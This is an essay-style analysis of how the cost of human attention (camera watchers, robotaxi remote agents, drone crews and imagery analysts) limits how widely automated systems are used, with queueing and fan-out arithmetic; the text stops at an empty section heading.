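# The cost of human attention as a limit on how widely AI systems are used

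## How the cost of people can limit a machine

Many automated systems can act only as often as a person is free to steer them, check their output or approve their actions. An owner who cannot pay for more of this labor cannot run the system on a larger scale, however cheap the machine becomes. This may have limited the use of drone fleets, content moderation, camera surveillance and, most recently, software agents, which are programs that use AI models to carry out tasks on a computer.

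Seoul had 113,273 surveillance cameras in August 2025 and 322 officers to watch them, according to The Korea Times' *Enhanced CCTV surveillance bolsters crime prevention across Seoul* (2025). That is about 350 cameras per officer, and more for each officer on duty, since all 322 can't work day and night. The officers therefore see very little of the footage live.

A Korean government brochure, K-스마트시티 우수기술's *지능형 선별 관제 시스템* (2023), puts the appropriate load at 50 cameras per person. Seoul would need roughly 2,270 officers watching screens at every hour to meet that figure, and several times as many on the payroll to cover nights and weekends. The cost of wages, rather than any Korean law, caps the share of footage that officers can watch at the level these numbers imply.

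### Attention cost and the binding constraint

The attention cost of a system is the human time, paid or unpaid, that it uses per action. An operator is anyone whose time the system needs in order to act, such as a drone pilot, an intelligence analyst, a content moderator, a person watching camera feeds, or a software agent's user who repeatedly clicks "allow".

Suppose a system needs *t* minutes of human time per action and its owner pays for *H* minutes a day. People can then support at most *H/t* actions a day. The number of machines sets a ceiling too, as do the demand for their work and the law, and the system's actual scale is the lowest of these:

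actions per day = min(*H/t*, hardware, demand, law)

A system acts more only when its lowest limit rises. If a city doubles its cameras but keeps the same number of watchers, for example, it gets no more live watching, because the number of watchers is the lowest limit.

Owners can increase *H* by hiring, but they will hire only while an extra action is worth more to them than the time it takes. The cost of attention therefore rules out low-value actions as well as limiting the total number. At a wage of $20 an hour, an action that needs three minutes of someone's time costs a dollar, and nobody will take it for a benefit of fifty cents. If the time falls to three seconds, the cost drops below two cents and a great many more actions become worth taking, some of them useful and some harmful.

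### Steering, checking and approving

Operators do three different jobs. One is steering, in which a person makes the decisions as the machine acts, like a pilot flying a drone by remote control. Each hour of flight takes at least an hour of someone's time, and the drone is useless without a pilot.

Checking means looking at what a machine has already produced or done. A moderator who reads posts flagged by a classifier is checking, and so is an officer who looks at a camera feed after an alert. Unlike with steering, the owner can choose to check everything, a tenth of it, or only what people complain about. How much human attention a checked system needs therefore depends partly on how much error its owner will tolerate.

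When a person's job is to approve, the machine proposes an action and waits until the person agrees. A general who approves a target does this job, and so does a programmer who decides whether a software agent may delete a folder.

Requiring a person to approve each action is stricter than having a person watch the machine and stop it if necessary. If the operator is busy, asleep or has quit, a machine that needs approval stops, while a machine that is only watched carries on. Requiring approval also limits the number of actions to the number of approvals. An owner who switches to watching can remove that limit without adding staff. The machine can then act ten times as often, and only the quality of the watching suffers.

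Approval can also become a formality without any change in the rules. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, and it need not come from laziness. If a machine is right 99 times in 100 and a proper check takes five minutes, the operator spends more than eight hours on checks for every error found. More accurate machines make this worse, because each check is less likely to find an error. Automation bias also leads operators who rely on alerts to stop looking for problems the software failed to flag.

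That second kind of mistake is easy to make about camera rooms. A Seoul official told The Korea Times that the city's newer cameras alert staff to unusual behaviour, which "guides monitoring officers on where to focus their attention". According to the brochure K-스마트시티 우수기술, one operator in Osan, a city south of Seoul, used to watch 500 cameras. After the city installed a system in 2022 that picks out feeds for attention, four operators watched about 2,200, or about 550 each. The brochure presents this as a gain in efficiency, and it may well be one, but each operator covers hardly more cameras than before. The software changed which feeds the operators look at, and they now depend on it to pick the right ones.

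The extreme case is nominal review, meaning human review that exists on paper but takes too little time to change outcomes. In Gumi, another Korean city, 32 people work round the clock in four teams, with four monitors and 604 cameras per person, according to fnnews' *'Smart Security' at the Center of Gumi City CCTV Integrated Control Center*. Someone who watched the cameras one at a time, for equal periods, could give each about 48 seconds in an eight-hour shift. Whether this is nominal review depends on the watchers' job, since they can follow up an emergency call but cannot watch every street. Nominal review pushes *t* in the formula towards zero without improving the machine, so the ceiling rises while the staff list and approval log look unchanged.

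### Simon on the scarcity of attention

The economist Herbert Simon described the general problem in his 1971 essay "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the main passages. Simon compares information to rabbits, which leave a world short of lettuce when there are many of them because they eat it. Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" and somebody has to ration what is left.

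That sentence became famous, but two less quoted points in the essay are more relevant to machines. One is that the recipient bears most of the cost of information. Simon suggested that friends calculate what the *New York Times* cost them, including the hours they spent reading it. A camera's purchase price is misleading in the same way, because it leaves out the cost of the watcher's time.

Simon also proposed a test for any new device or department, which is that it lightens the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it passes on. A plain camera fails because someone must watch its feed, but one that sends an alert only when a person collapses in front of it passes, provided false alarms are few. Organisations often skip this test. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes Simon's example of a Foreign Office whose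 teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. It bought much faster printers, but apparently no one asked whether the people reading the dispatches, including the minister, could keep up.

Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who also spoke in the panel discussion of Simon's paper, objected that attention is a series of operations: noticing a target, tracking it, interpreting it, deciding on a response, carrying the response out and learning from the result. Seoul's software automates the noticing and tracking, but officers still interpret and decide. Automating one step may make the next one the bottleneck. Another panelist, the economist Martin Shubik, pointed out that full financial accounts do not protect an ordinary shareholder, who can be swindled more easily when the footnotes are too hard to follow. An operator who gets more material to review but no more time is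 in much the same position.

### A ceiling that nobody chose

Scarce attention, which Simon saw as a nuisance for good design to reduce, may also have protected people. A structural constraint is a physical or economic obstacle that protects people from an act even though no law forbids it. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) gave this idea its fullest legal treatment. Surden, a legal scholar, distinguishes obstacles built on purpose, such as fences, from "latent" ones, which are side effects of the state of technology. The leading example is the paper court file. Court records were open to the public and held social security numbers and financial details, but finding one person's details meant going to the records office, making requests to a clerk and searching thousands of pages by hand. Hardly anyone did this on a large scale, so the details stayed private in practice until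 courts put searchable files on the web.

The thesis applies this to the people who run machines. Its strongest form is that payroll limited how much automated systems could do, and that because nobody had chosen this limit as a safeguard, nobody replaces it when it disappears.

Surden's account gives reasons to take the last step seriously. While an obstacle protects people, officials have no reason to ask what is protecting them, so the lack of a law does not mean that anyone decided to leave them unprotected. The obstacle may also be stronger than a law would have been, because a prohibitive cost stops nearly everyone beforehand, while a law punishes only some offenders after the fact. And the obstacle can disappear without any change in the law. If a legislature repealed a privacy law, the people who lost by it would know what they had lost and whom to blame, but they lose the same protection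 without a vote when a search becomes cheap.

Cheap attention can also be used on old recordings. Korea's Smart City Solutions' *AI-based Selective Monitoring System* (2023), the English edition of the government brochure, advertises a search through 100 hours of stored video in about ten minutes. People who walked past an unwatched camera had some protection at the time, but they no longer have it if the footage still exists.

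This limit also has drawbacks. Surden stresses that structural constraints are crude and block harmless or valuable conduct along with harmful conduct. Seoul had too few watchers for its officers to follow ordinary people around, but the same shortage meant that someone could collapse on camera unseen. Seoul is now spending 27.1 billion won to add generative AI to the camera network, and OECD's *Seoul Deploys Generative AI CCTV to Enhance Urban Safety* (2026) reports that the system has detected a fallen citizen and potential fires.

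Surden mostly describes structural constraints as all-or-nothing, lost suddenly when technology removes them, but acknowledges at one point that they can weaken gradually. A wage bill seems more like the gradual kind, because it can shrink a little each year. That gives legislators time to respond, but perhaps no single event will ever prompt them to do so.

### Rival readings, and how to tell them apart

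Four other readings compete with the thesis:

- Machines were too unreliable to act alone, and people stayed because someone had to catch the errors.
- Law and liability held owners back, and would have done so even if staff had cost nothing.
- Hardware or demand ran out first, so that more operators would have had nothing more to operate.
- The cost of people moves elsewhere when it leaves the payroll, to users, contractors or those who live with the mistakes, and does not vanish.

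The simplest evidence that human attention is the limit is a queue of work waiting for people, such as unseen footage, aircraft grounded for lack of a crew, or a backlog of flagged posts. If hardware or demand is the limit, trained operators sit idle. A change in staffing while the machines stay the same is stronger evidence. If an owner hires more operators, or moves the work to a country with lower wages, and the system then acts more, neither hardware nor demand can have been the limit.

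If law limits the use of a machine, use should jump when the rule changes, and should differ between countries that have the same machines and similar wages. But some rules require a person for each machine. In those cases the law limits use through the wage bill, and somebody did choose that limit.

Unreliability is much harder to separate from attention cost, because it helps determine *t*. A machine that often errs needs more checking, and extra staff will let it do more whether the limit is unreliability or the cost of attention. The order of events can help distinguish the two. If owners kept their operators until error rates fell, unreliability was probably the limit. If they removed people while the machine was making as many mistakes as ever, they were saving money. The clearest evidence that attention cost was the limit would be systems that worked well enough for years but stayed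 small until labour became cheap.

To tell whether an AI system has reduced human work or only moved it, one has to count all the hours people spend on each action, paid and unpaid, before and after the system is introduced. A company can halve its moderation staff and report a saving while its users spend more time on appeals.

The claim that nobody replaces the lost limit needs separate evidence, because it could be false even if payroll was the limit. If the claim is true, there should be a long gap between the fall in attention cost and any new cap, warrant requirement or staffing rule. If legislators or owners regularly introduced such limits soon after the cost fell, people had understood that they were relying on payroll to limit the machine's use.

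## How many machines one person can supervise

The ceiling of *H/t* assumes that a person spends time on every action. Many owners have people look at only some of a system's actions, and the fraction they look at, the review share, changes the arithmetic a great deal:

actions per day = operator seconds available / (seconds per review × review share)

One hundred operators who each work eight hours a day have 2.88 million seconds in total. If they review every action and spend 30 seconds on each, the system can act 96,000 times a day. If they review one action in twenty, it can act 1.92 million times a day with the same staff and the same time spent on each review.

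An owner who wants more scale can hire more operators, shorten the reviews or review a smaller share. Another 100 operators would double both the maximum scale and the wage bill. Cutting each review from 30 seconds to 3 raises the maximum tenfold, but the time saved may come from a better screen layout or from operators no longer checking properly. Reviewing a smaller share is usually the cheapest option because it can be as simple as changing a setting.

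Reviewing only a sample of actions also lets through errors that a manager who counts only corrections would not notice. Suppose the machine gets 1% of its actions wrong and reviewers catch every error they see. If they review all of 96,000 actions, they catch all 960 errors. If they review a random 5% of 1.92 million actions, they still check 96,000 and catch about 960 errors, but roughly 18,000 more get through.

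Owners can do better than random sampling if they send people the actions with the lowest confidence scores. This works only to the extent that the scores track the machine's accuracy, because reviewers won't see errors that received high scores.

Another weakness of the formula is that it treats the day as one pool of seconds. An operator can't save an idle minute at four in the morning for five in the afternoon, so anyone who supervises several machines at once has to consider when they need attention as well as how much they need in total.

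### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can supervise at once without leaving any of them waiting too long. In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed estimating it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again.

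Imagine a delivery robot that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. While it runs, the operator has nine free minutes and can help nine other robots. Counting the first robot, one person can handle ten:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The figure would rise to 19 if the robot could run alone for eighteen minutes, or if it needed only thirty seconds of help.

Ten is optimistic, though. The operator needs a moment to work out where the next robot is and what has gone wrong. Two robots may need help at once, or the operator may not notice that one has stopped. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, worked with colleagues on a version that adds this waiting time to the denominator:

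fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot waits a minute on average, fan-out falls from 10 to 5.5, so the operator can handle five. Cummings and Paul Mitchell tested the effect of waiting in 2008 with simulated drones. Allowing for waits cut the predicted number of vehicles per person by up to 67%, mostly because operators were slow to notice that a vehicle needed them. Even when the automation left people only exceptions to handle, the prediction fell by 36%.

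### Why delays rise so fast

In the calculation that gave ten robots, the operator is busy every minute of the day. That sounds efficient, but it would produce very long waits as soon as the robots stopped taking neat turns. In the simplest model of a queue, requests reach one operator at random times and take a randomly varying time to answer. If the operator is busy for a fraction *ρ* of the time, the average wait before help begins is

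wait = *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × average time to answer

When an operator is busy 70% of the time, the average request waits about 2.3 times as long as an answer takes. The wait is 9 times as long at 90% and 19 times at 95%. Going from 90% to 95% takes only about 6% more requests but doubles the wait, because random requests tend to come in bunches and the operator has half as much spare time to clear the backlog. Operators can't use quiet spells to get ahead, because they can't answer requests before they arrive.

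Large teams do much better. If 70 people share one queue, somebody is usually free even when the team as a whole is very busy. The table is based on an average answer time of 30 seconds.

| Share of time busy | Average wait, one operator | Average wait, 70 operators sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 seconds | under a tenth of a second |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | about 1 second |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | about 5 seconds |

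A big team can therefore run nearly full and still answer almost at once, but short waits give little warning of trouble. Seventy people who take 30 seconds per answer can handle 140 requests a minute. If 168 a minute arrive, the queue grows by 28 every minute, and after half an hour 840 requests are waiting and a new one takes six minutes to reach the front. The table also assumes that requests are independent, so its figures don't apply on a day when the same event troubles every machine.

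### Watching for rare events

A person who looks in time may still fail to see the problem. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a test using a blank clock face with a single hand that moved one small step every second. The hand moved a double step twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, and the volunteer had to press a key each time.

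In two-hour sessions that Mackworth reported in a 1948 paper, *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, volunteers missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second, 27% in the third and 28% in the fourth. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. Nearly all of it had happened by the end of the first hour, which is a problem for anyone planning eight-hour shifts. Mackworth also found that people kept up their early performance if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or if they heard after each signal whether they had caught it.

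Many later experiments reproduced the decline, although its size depends heavily on the task. Psychologists still dispute the cause. Some think sustained watching is hard work that drains a limited capacity, while others think the task is so dull that minds wander. A third possibility is that people see the signals nearly as well as before but become less willing to report them, having learned how rare they are. David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued in 2016 that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity comes from the way researchers measure it. The cause matters in practice because rest should help a tired watcher but won't do much for one who has correctly learned that signals are rare. Critics also doubt that results from a blank clock apply well to real control rooms, where the work is more varied and a miss has consequences.

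People are more likely to miss something rare, even when they haven't been watching for long. In a 2005 study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures, similar to X-rays of luggage, for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A more accurate machine gives its operator less reason to check, and its remaining errors may also be harder to spot because they are rarer.

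### Robotaxis that ask for help

Robotaxi companies have tried to avoid having a person watch each car by having the car call someone when it needs help. Much of the public evidence about this remote work comes from an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven use remote staff who advise the vehicle's software, which then decides whether to take the advice. For example, Aurora's staff can suggest how to handle an unusual road closure but can't steer, brake or accelerate its trucks, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Tesla also lets its staff drive a stuck car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort.

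Waymo gave the most detailed figures. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 cars. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to a shared pool of agents, and the next free one answers, usually within seconds. Agents do not monitor particular vehicles. Some questions are only about whether a car is clean or still has a passenger in it, while others call for a path around an obstacle.

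Seventy agents on duty at all times supply 11,760 hours a week, during which the fleet gives over 400,000 rides and drives over four million miles. By this rough estimate, Waymo pays for less than two minutes of remote assistance per ride, or about 11 seconds per mile. A taxi driver who averages 15 miles an hour spends four minutes on each mile, more than twenty times as much. At $20 an hour, the agents would cost about 60 cents a ride, and probably less, since half of them work in the Philippines. The estimate leaves out the people who clean, charge and retrieve the cars, and in its reply to Markey, Waymo describes the agents as a small part of the staff behind the fleet.

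Calculating Waymo's fan-out requires knowing how often the cars ask for help and how long an answer takes. The figure of 43 doesn't measure it, because the fleet of 3,000 presumably includes cars that are charging or parked, and agents spend some of their time waiting for work. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the inquiry, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Waymo called the numbers trade secrets and argued that a raw count would mean little, because the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent replies.

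The staffing figures do set an upper limit. If each answer took 30 seconds and all 70 agents were busy all the time, they could give 140 answers a minute, while the fleet covers about 400 miles a minute on average. The cars could then get an answer every three miles at most. The true figure might be one in thirty miles or one in three hundred, and nothing Waymo has published settles it. A post that Human Progress quotes takes the ratio as proof that Waymo's software handles the vast majority of driving situations without human input. The ratio does rule out remote driving, since 70 people can't drive a fleet that size, but it is compatible with a fair amount of help. (According to the same post, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, and have since relaxed the rule.)

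Motional reported that the share of its remote sessions concerning unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%. The cars have evidently become better at driving around such obstacles. But Motional didn't give a rate, and the total number of sessions could have risen or fallen while that share shrank, so we can't tell whether its staff can now supervise more cars.

Newer ratios are hard to find. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, estimates that Waymo had 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles by October 2026. With the 70 agents reported in February, that would be roughly 60 cars per agent, but Waymo has probably changed its staffing since then. The company says requests for help grow more slowly than miles driven, as one would expect if the software is improving. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo declined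 at a hearing in March to give city supervisors its ratio of remote operators to vehicles.

The supply of people does not seem to limit the number of robotaxis on an ordinary day, at least at Waymo. Its cars get answers in seconds, the agents cost little per ride, and Herger describes the company as needing more vehicles for its expansion. Staffing could limit the fleet at Zoox, which told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time and, if necessary, will bring in more of them, move work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available.

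The companies also differ in how they protect their staff from fatigue. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora uses 12-hour shifts with breaks. Waymo's agents can log out whenever they are tired, and the system passes their work to someone else. Mackworth's results apply only loosely to this work, because answering a stream of questions is more stimulating than watching a clock, but they would apply more closely to a long, quiet shift.

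### A wrong answer in Austin

When cars consult a person only in uncertain cases, each answer matters more. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out while it picked up children. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, but there was no crash.

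Markey's office used the case to cast doubt on the companies' assurance that their software would reject dangerous advice. On that point the office seems right, because the car had stopped correctly and the agent, who was there to make it safer, let it go. The office also asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, which makes a foreign licence or a long-distance link a less likely explanation. Waymo says signals take about 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and its American centres, and about 250 for centres abroad. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

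Alternatively, the agent may have made a mistake, perhaps because of a poor view or a hurried look. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, which conflict whenever a picture is unclear. A second reviewer would catch some of these errors but would double the attention required.

Software faults are part of the problem, along with the human side. Austin's school district had been reporting Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses since the start of the school year, and Waymo recalled over 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct the software. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to the federal road safety regulator came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Unreliable software is a better explanation than a shortage of people for why people are still needed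 here.

### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but in some cases they also send a human agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

This caused little trouble for several hours. Some lights had failed by noon, but Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that requests rose far above their usual level, and answers began to slow, only at about 5 pm. The company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some cars stopped more than once, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistook the number of stops for the number of cars when it described more than 1,500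 confused robotaxis. The count also includes stops caused by ordinary congestion rather than dark lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

The timing fits a large shared queue, where extra work causes little delay until demand exceeds the team's capacity. Waymo has not published its request counts for the evening, but a rough calculation shows that a few hundred cars could have overloaded the team. If 400 cars had each sent one request every two minutes, the team would have received 200 requests a minute. Seventy agents taking 30 seconds per request could have answered 140 a minute, and they were also responsible for cars in the rest of the country.

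A backlog on the road can also grow because a car waiting at a crossing blocks the cars behind it, which may then need help too. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, noted in a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case. An agent who answers one question and returns to the pool will have trouble seeing the jam.

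People outside the company also had to wait. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, apparently most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and firefighters on their way to the substation had to move another car themselves. The city cautioned that it could not cleanly separate the harm caused by the cars from the harm caused by the power cut. Even so, the robotaxi service needed work from dispatchers who were not on Waymo's payroll and were already handling 40% more emergency calls than usual.

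Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The two aren't fully separate, since the software generated the requests that the organisation couldn't answer. Cummings argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. A 2024 California law addresses one of the two queues. It gives companies until July 2026 to provide a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds.

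Waymo could have responded by keeping many more agents in reserve, but they would have had little to do on most days. At the March hearing, its product director Chinmay Jain told supervisors that the company can increase the supply of remote assistance as demand rises. Its incident response manager Sam Cooper said the company had improved staffing for major incidents. Cooper could not say how many people the company had added.

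The change Waymo described most fully was to its cars. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests about dark traffic lights. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days, and that "we are now refining them to match our current scale". In other words, it cut the review share once the fleet had grown too large for its reviewers. This may well be an improvement, because a car that crosses safely on its own is better than one that blocks an ambulance while it waits for permission. Whether it reduces safety depends on how often the agents' answers had changed what a car did. Markey also asked the seven companies for that proportion, but none gave it.

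## Drone patrols and the crews behind them

Unlike Waymo's cars, which drive themselves and only occasionally need a person, the drones that the US Air Force flew over Iraq and Afghanistan needed several people throughout each flight. A pilot, usually at a base in the United States, steered the aircraft over a satellite link while a sensor operator pointed its cameras. The main armed types were the Predator, which the Air Force retired in 2018, and the larger Reaper.

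The Air Force counts its drone operations in combat air patrols. One patrol keeps an aircraft over an area around the clock, and generally takes three drones in the region and a fourth at home for training. In 2012 it also commonly took 170 people, according to *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon. An Air Force spokesman quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gave the same figure, and said a patrol by the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance aircraft, took about 260 people, including about 160 imagery analysts.

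Pilots and sensor operators made up less than 15% of the staff, according to Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems*, which takes that share from a chart in the board's report. The chart lists 76 maintainers and 52 analysts for each Predator patrol. For the Global Hawk, it lists 108 maintainers and only 96 analysts, so the board and the spokesman probably counted analysts differently. The Guardian's July 2015 graphic, *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area*, has a more detailed breakdown that adds up to 212 people.

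| Job | People | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 14 | Steering the aircraft |
| Sensor operators | 14 | Steering the cameras |
| Mission coordinators | 10 | Keeping the crew informed |
| Video crew | 30 | Checking the video |
| Signals intelligence staff | 12 | Checking intercepted signals |
| Maintenance staff | 77 | Looking after aircraft and equipment |
| Leadership | 39 | Command |
| Weapons and tactics staff | 16 | Planning |

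The pilots, sensor operators, coordinators, video crew and signals staff come to 80 people, or 38% of the total. Their time is the human attention the patrol requires, because they spend it on what the drone is doing and seeing. Maintenance takes another 77 people. A drone that flew itself and analysed its own video would still need the maintenance staff and somebody to command them.

One aircraft needed 14 pilots partly because a week has 168 hours, so filling a single seat around the clock takes more than four full-time people, even if nobody trains or takes leave. Crews also overlap while one drone flies out to relieve another. Four of the 14 pilots appear to have handled only takeoff and landing, working from near the runway. U.S. Air Forces Central explains that the delay on the satellite link makes those phases hard to fly from America.

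By the same arithmetic, a staff of 52 analysts is enough to have about a dozen on duty at any hour. One Predator could therefore occupy about 14 people at once, including the pilot and sensor operator, whereas Waymo has one remote agent for every 43 cars.

Some of this labour resulted from haste. The Defense Science Board found that the Air Force had rushed into war aircraft built to demonstrate remote control, with little thought for which tasks a computer could take over. When the aircraft proved brittle in new uses, units added people to compensate. The board estimated that automatic takeoff and landing could reduce about 30% of the Predator's operating costs.

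The Global Hawk is easier to fly than the Predator because it follows a planned route with little steering. But its patrols needed more people, since its sensors collected much more for analysts to look at.

### Crews, aircraft or bandwidth

The Air Force flew five patrols in 2004 and 39 by December 2009, including one by a Global Hawk, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Indispensable Weapon* (2010). By 2015 it flew 60, according to *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. *Predator Combat Air Patrols Double in One Year* (2008) reports that the Pentagon had aimed for 21 Predator patrols by 2010, but the 24th began in May 2008. Demand did not limit the number of patrols. In 2016 the general in charge of them told a Senate committee that demand was "insatiable".

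It is harder to say what held the number to five in 2004. The Air Force was buying aircraft, setting up control stations and training crews all at once. Pentagon spending on drones rose from $284 million in 2000 to $3.3 billion in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012). This increase suggests that hardware was at least part of the early limit.

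The evidence suggests that by late 2009 a shortage of crews was limiting drone patrols. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that whether a drone stayed over its target for ten hours or twenty often depended on whether a fresh crew was available. The Air Force had barred people in six drone-related specialties from leaving the field, recalled reservists and asked navigators to retrain as drone pilots. Time (2012) reported that the Pentagon was halving its future purchases of Reapers, from 48 a year to 24, citing tight budgets and a shortage of skilled people. The budget cuts make this evidence less clear, but a service with spare crews and too few aircraft would be unlikely to blame a lack of people.

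According to an officer at the main Predator and Reaper wing, mission planners also had to work out where they would find people to fly before they arranged a launch site, control stations and aircraft. The officer spoke to Clausen for *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*.

GAO found that the shortage persisted even as the workforce grew. In August 2015 the Air Force had 908 drone pilots for 1,168 funded posts, a gap of 22%. Four years later it had 1,320 pilots for 1,652 posts, a gap of 20%. The gap for sensor operators widened from under 10% in 2016 to 28% in 2019.

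These gaps do not correspond directly to missing patrols, because the Air Force was adding posts partly to give crews regular time away from combat, for training and leave, by 2024. Until then, it kept patrols flying with too few people, in what GAO describes as a constant surge since 2007. Crews gave up rest and training to keep up, so the patrols took more of their attention than payroll figures reflect.

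The Air Force also couldn't get more human attention just by spending more. It could offer pilots retention bonuses of up to $35,000, but a new pilot took about a year to train, and there weren't enough instructors. In 2015 the training squadrons at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico had 63% of their planned staff. Officials later temporarily shortened the course to cope.

The Air Force's rules on who could fly also helped limit drone patrols. Its drone pilots were nearly all officers, and it did not create a career for people who flew only drones until 2010. Those specialists made up 18% of its drone pilots in December 2013 and 64% six years later. The Air Force chose this part of the limit, though apparently not to restrain the use of drones.

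There is much less evidence that bandwidth limited the number of patrols. The Defense Science Board noted that the Global Hawk uses a great deal of bandwidth, and slow links kept data from reaching analysts on ships, but neither fact shows that a lack of bandwidth prevented a patrol from flying.

In May 2024 Air Force officials told GAO that they now had enough crews because retention was high, and enough instructors because the number of crews needing training had changed. That suggests demand had also eased, as might be expected after the US withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021.

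### More video than analysts could watch

A Predator needs a pilot to fly, but not an analyst, so a shortage of analysts limited what the military learned from its patrols more than how many it flew.

By January 2010 Lieutenant General David Deptula, the Air Force's head of intelligence, had warned that the service would soon be "swimming in sensors and drowning in data". One reason was Gorgon Stare, a pod the Air Force was about to fit to its Reapers. It could send up to ten video feeds from a single aircraft, creating work for up to ten times as many watchers without requiring more pilots.

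The Defense Science Board reported that the growth in Predator data had required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. *Data Flood* (2014), a study for the Navy by the research organisation RAND, found that as little as 5% of what surveillance systems collected reached the Navy analysts who needed it. For analysts on ships, slow connections were a large part of the reason. The two 5% figures measure different things, and neither is the share of video that people watched. A low share may not be a great loss if most of the footage shows an empty road.

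RAND forecast that by 2016 the Navy's analysts would be unable to finish a minimum number of tasks in time. It also found inefficiency that had little to do with headcount. Analysts commonly estimated that they spent 80% of their time searching for the right data and 20% examining it. Most worked on tasks from their own area, so one office could be overloaded while another had time to spare. In RAND's simulations, imagery analysts got more done when they shared work across a region or the whole world, for the same reason that Waymo's agents answer faster from a shared queue.

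Sharing work makes better use of analysts' hours but does not reduce the amount of video. In *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)* (2013), Cordova, Millard and colleagues recommended software that directs analysts to the frames most likely to matter, so they review a smaller share of the video.

The best-known estimate of the backlog is from *GEOINT 2017 Symposium* (2017), a speech by Robert Cardillo, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government. Cardillo estimated that NGA would need eight million analysts to examine by hand the commercial satellite imagery it expected over the next 20 years. Federal News Network reported six million, so the figure isn't very precise. It also excludes drone video, which Cardillo separately criticised as extremely costly and inefficient to analyse.

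No government would hire eight million people to do this, and most of the images would not be worth an analyst's time. The estimate is better evidence of how many images could be examined if examining them cost almost nothing. Cardillo hoped to automate 75% of analysts' tasks, but even that would leave work for two million people. Software would have to examine most images without a person seeing them. Earlier in Cardillo's career, an image that no analyst looked at just went into the library.

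Rick Adams reports in *Managing Big Data in Defense* that researchers at the University of Missouri used software to search nearly 90,000 square kilometres of southeastern China for missile sites. The software took 42 minutes, compared with 60 hours for people, and matched their 90% accuracy. Repeating that search by hand every day would take ten or eleven full-time analysts. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to bring similar software to drone video.

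### One person, several aircraft

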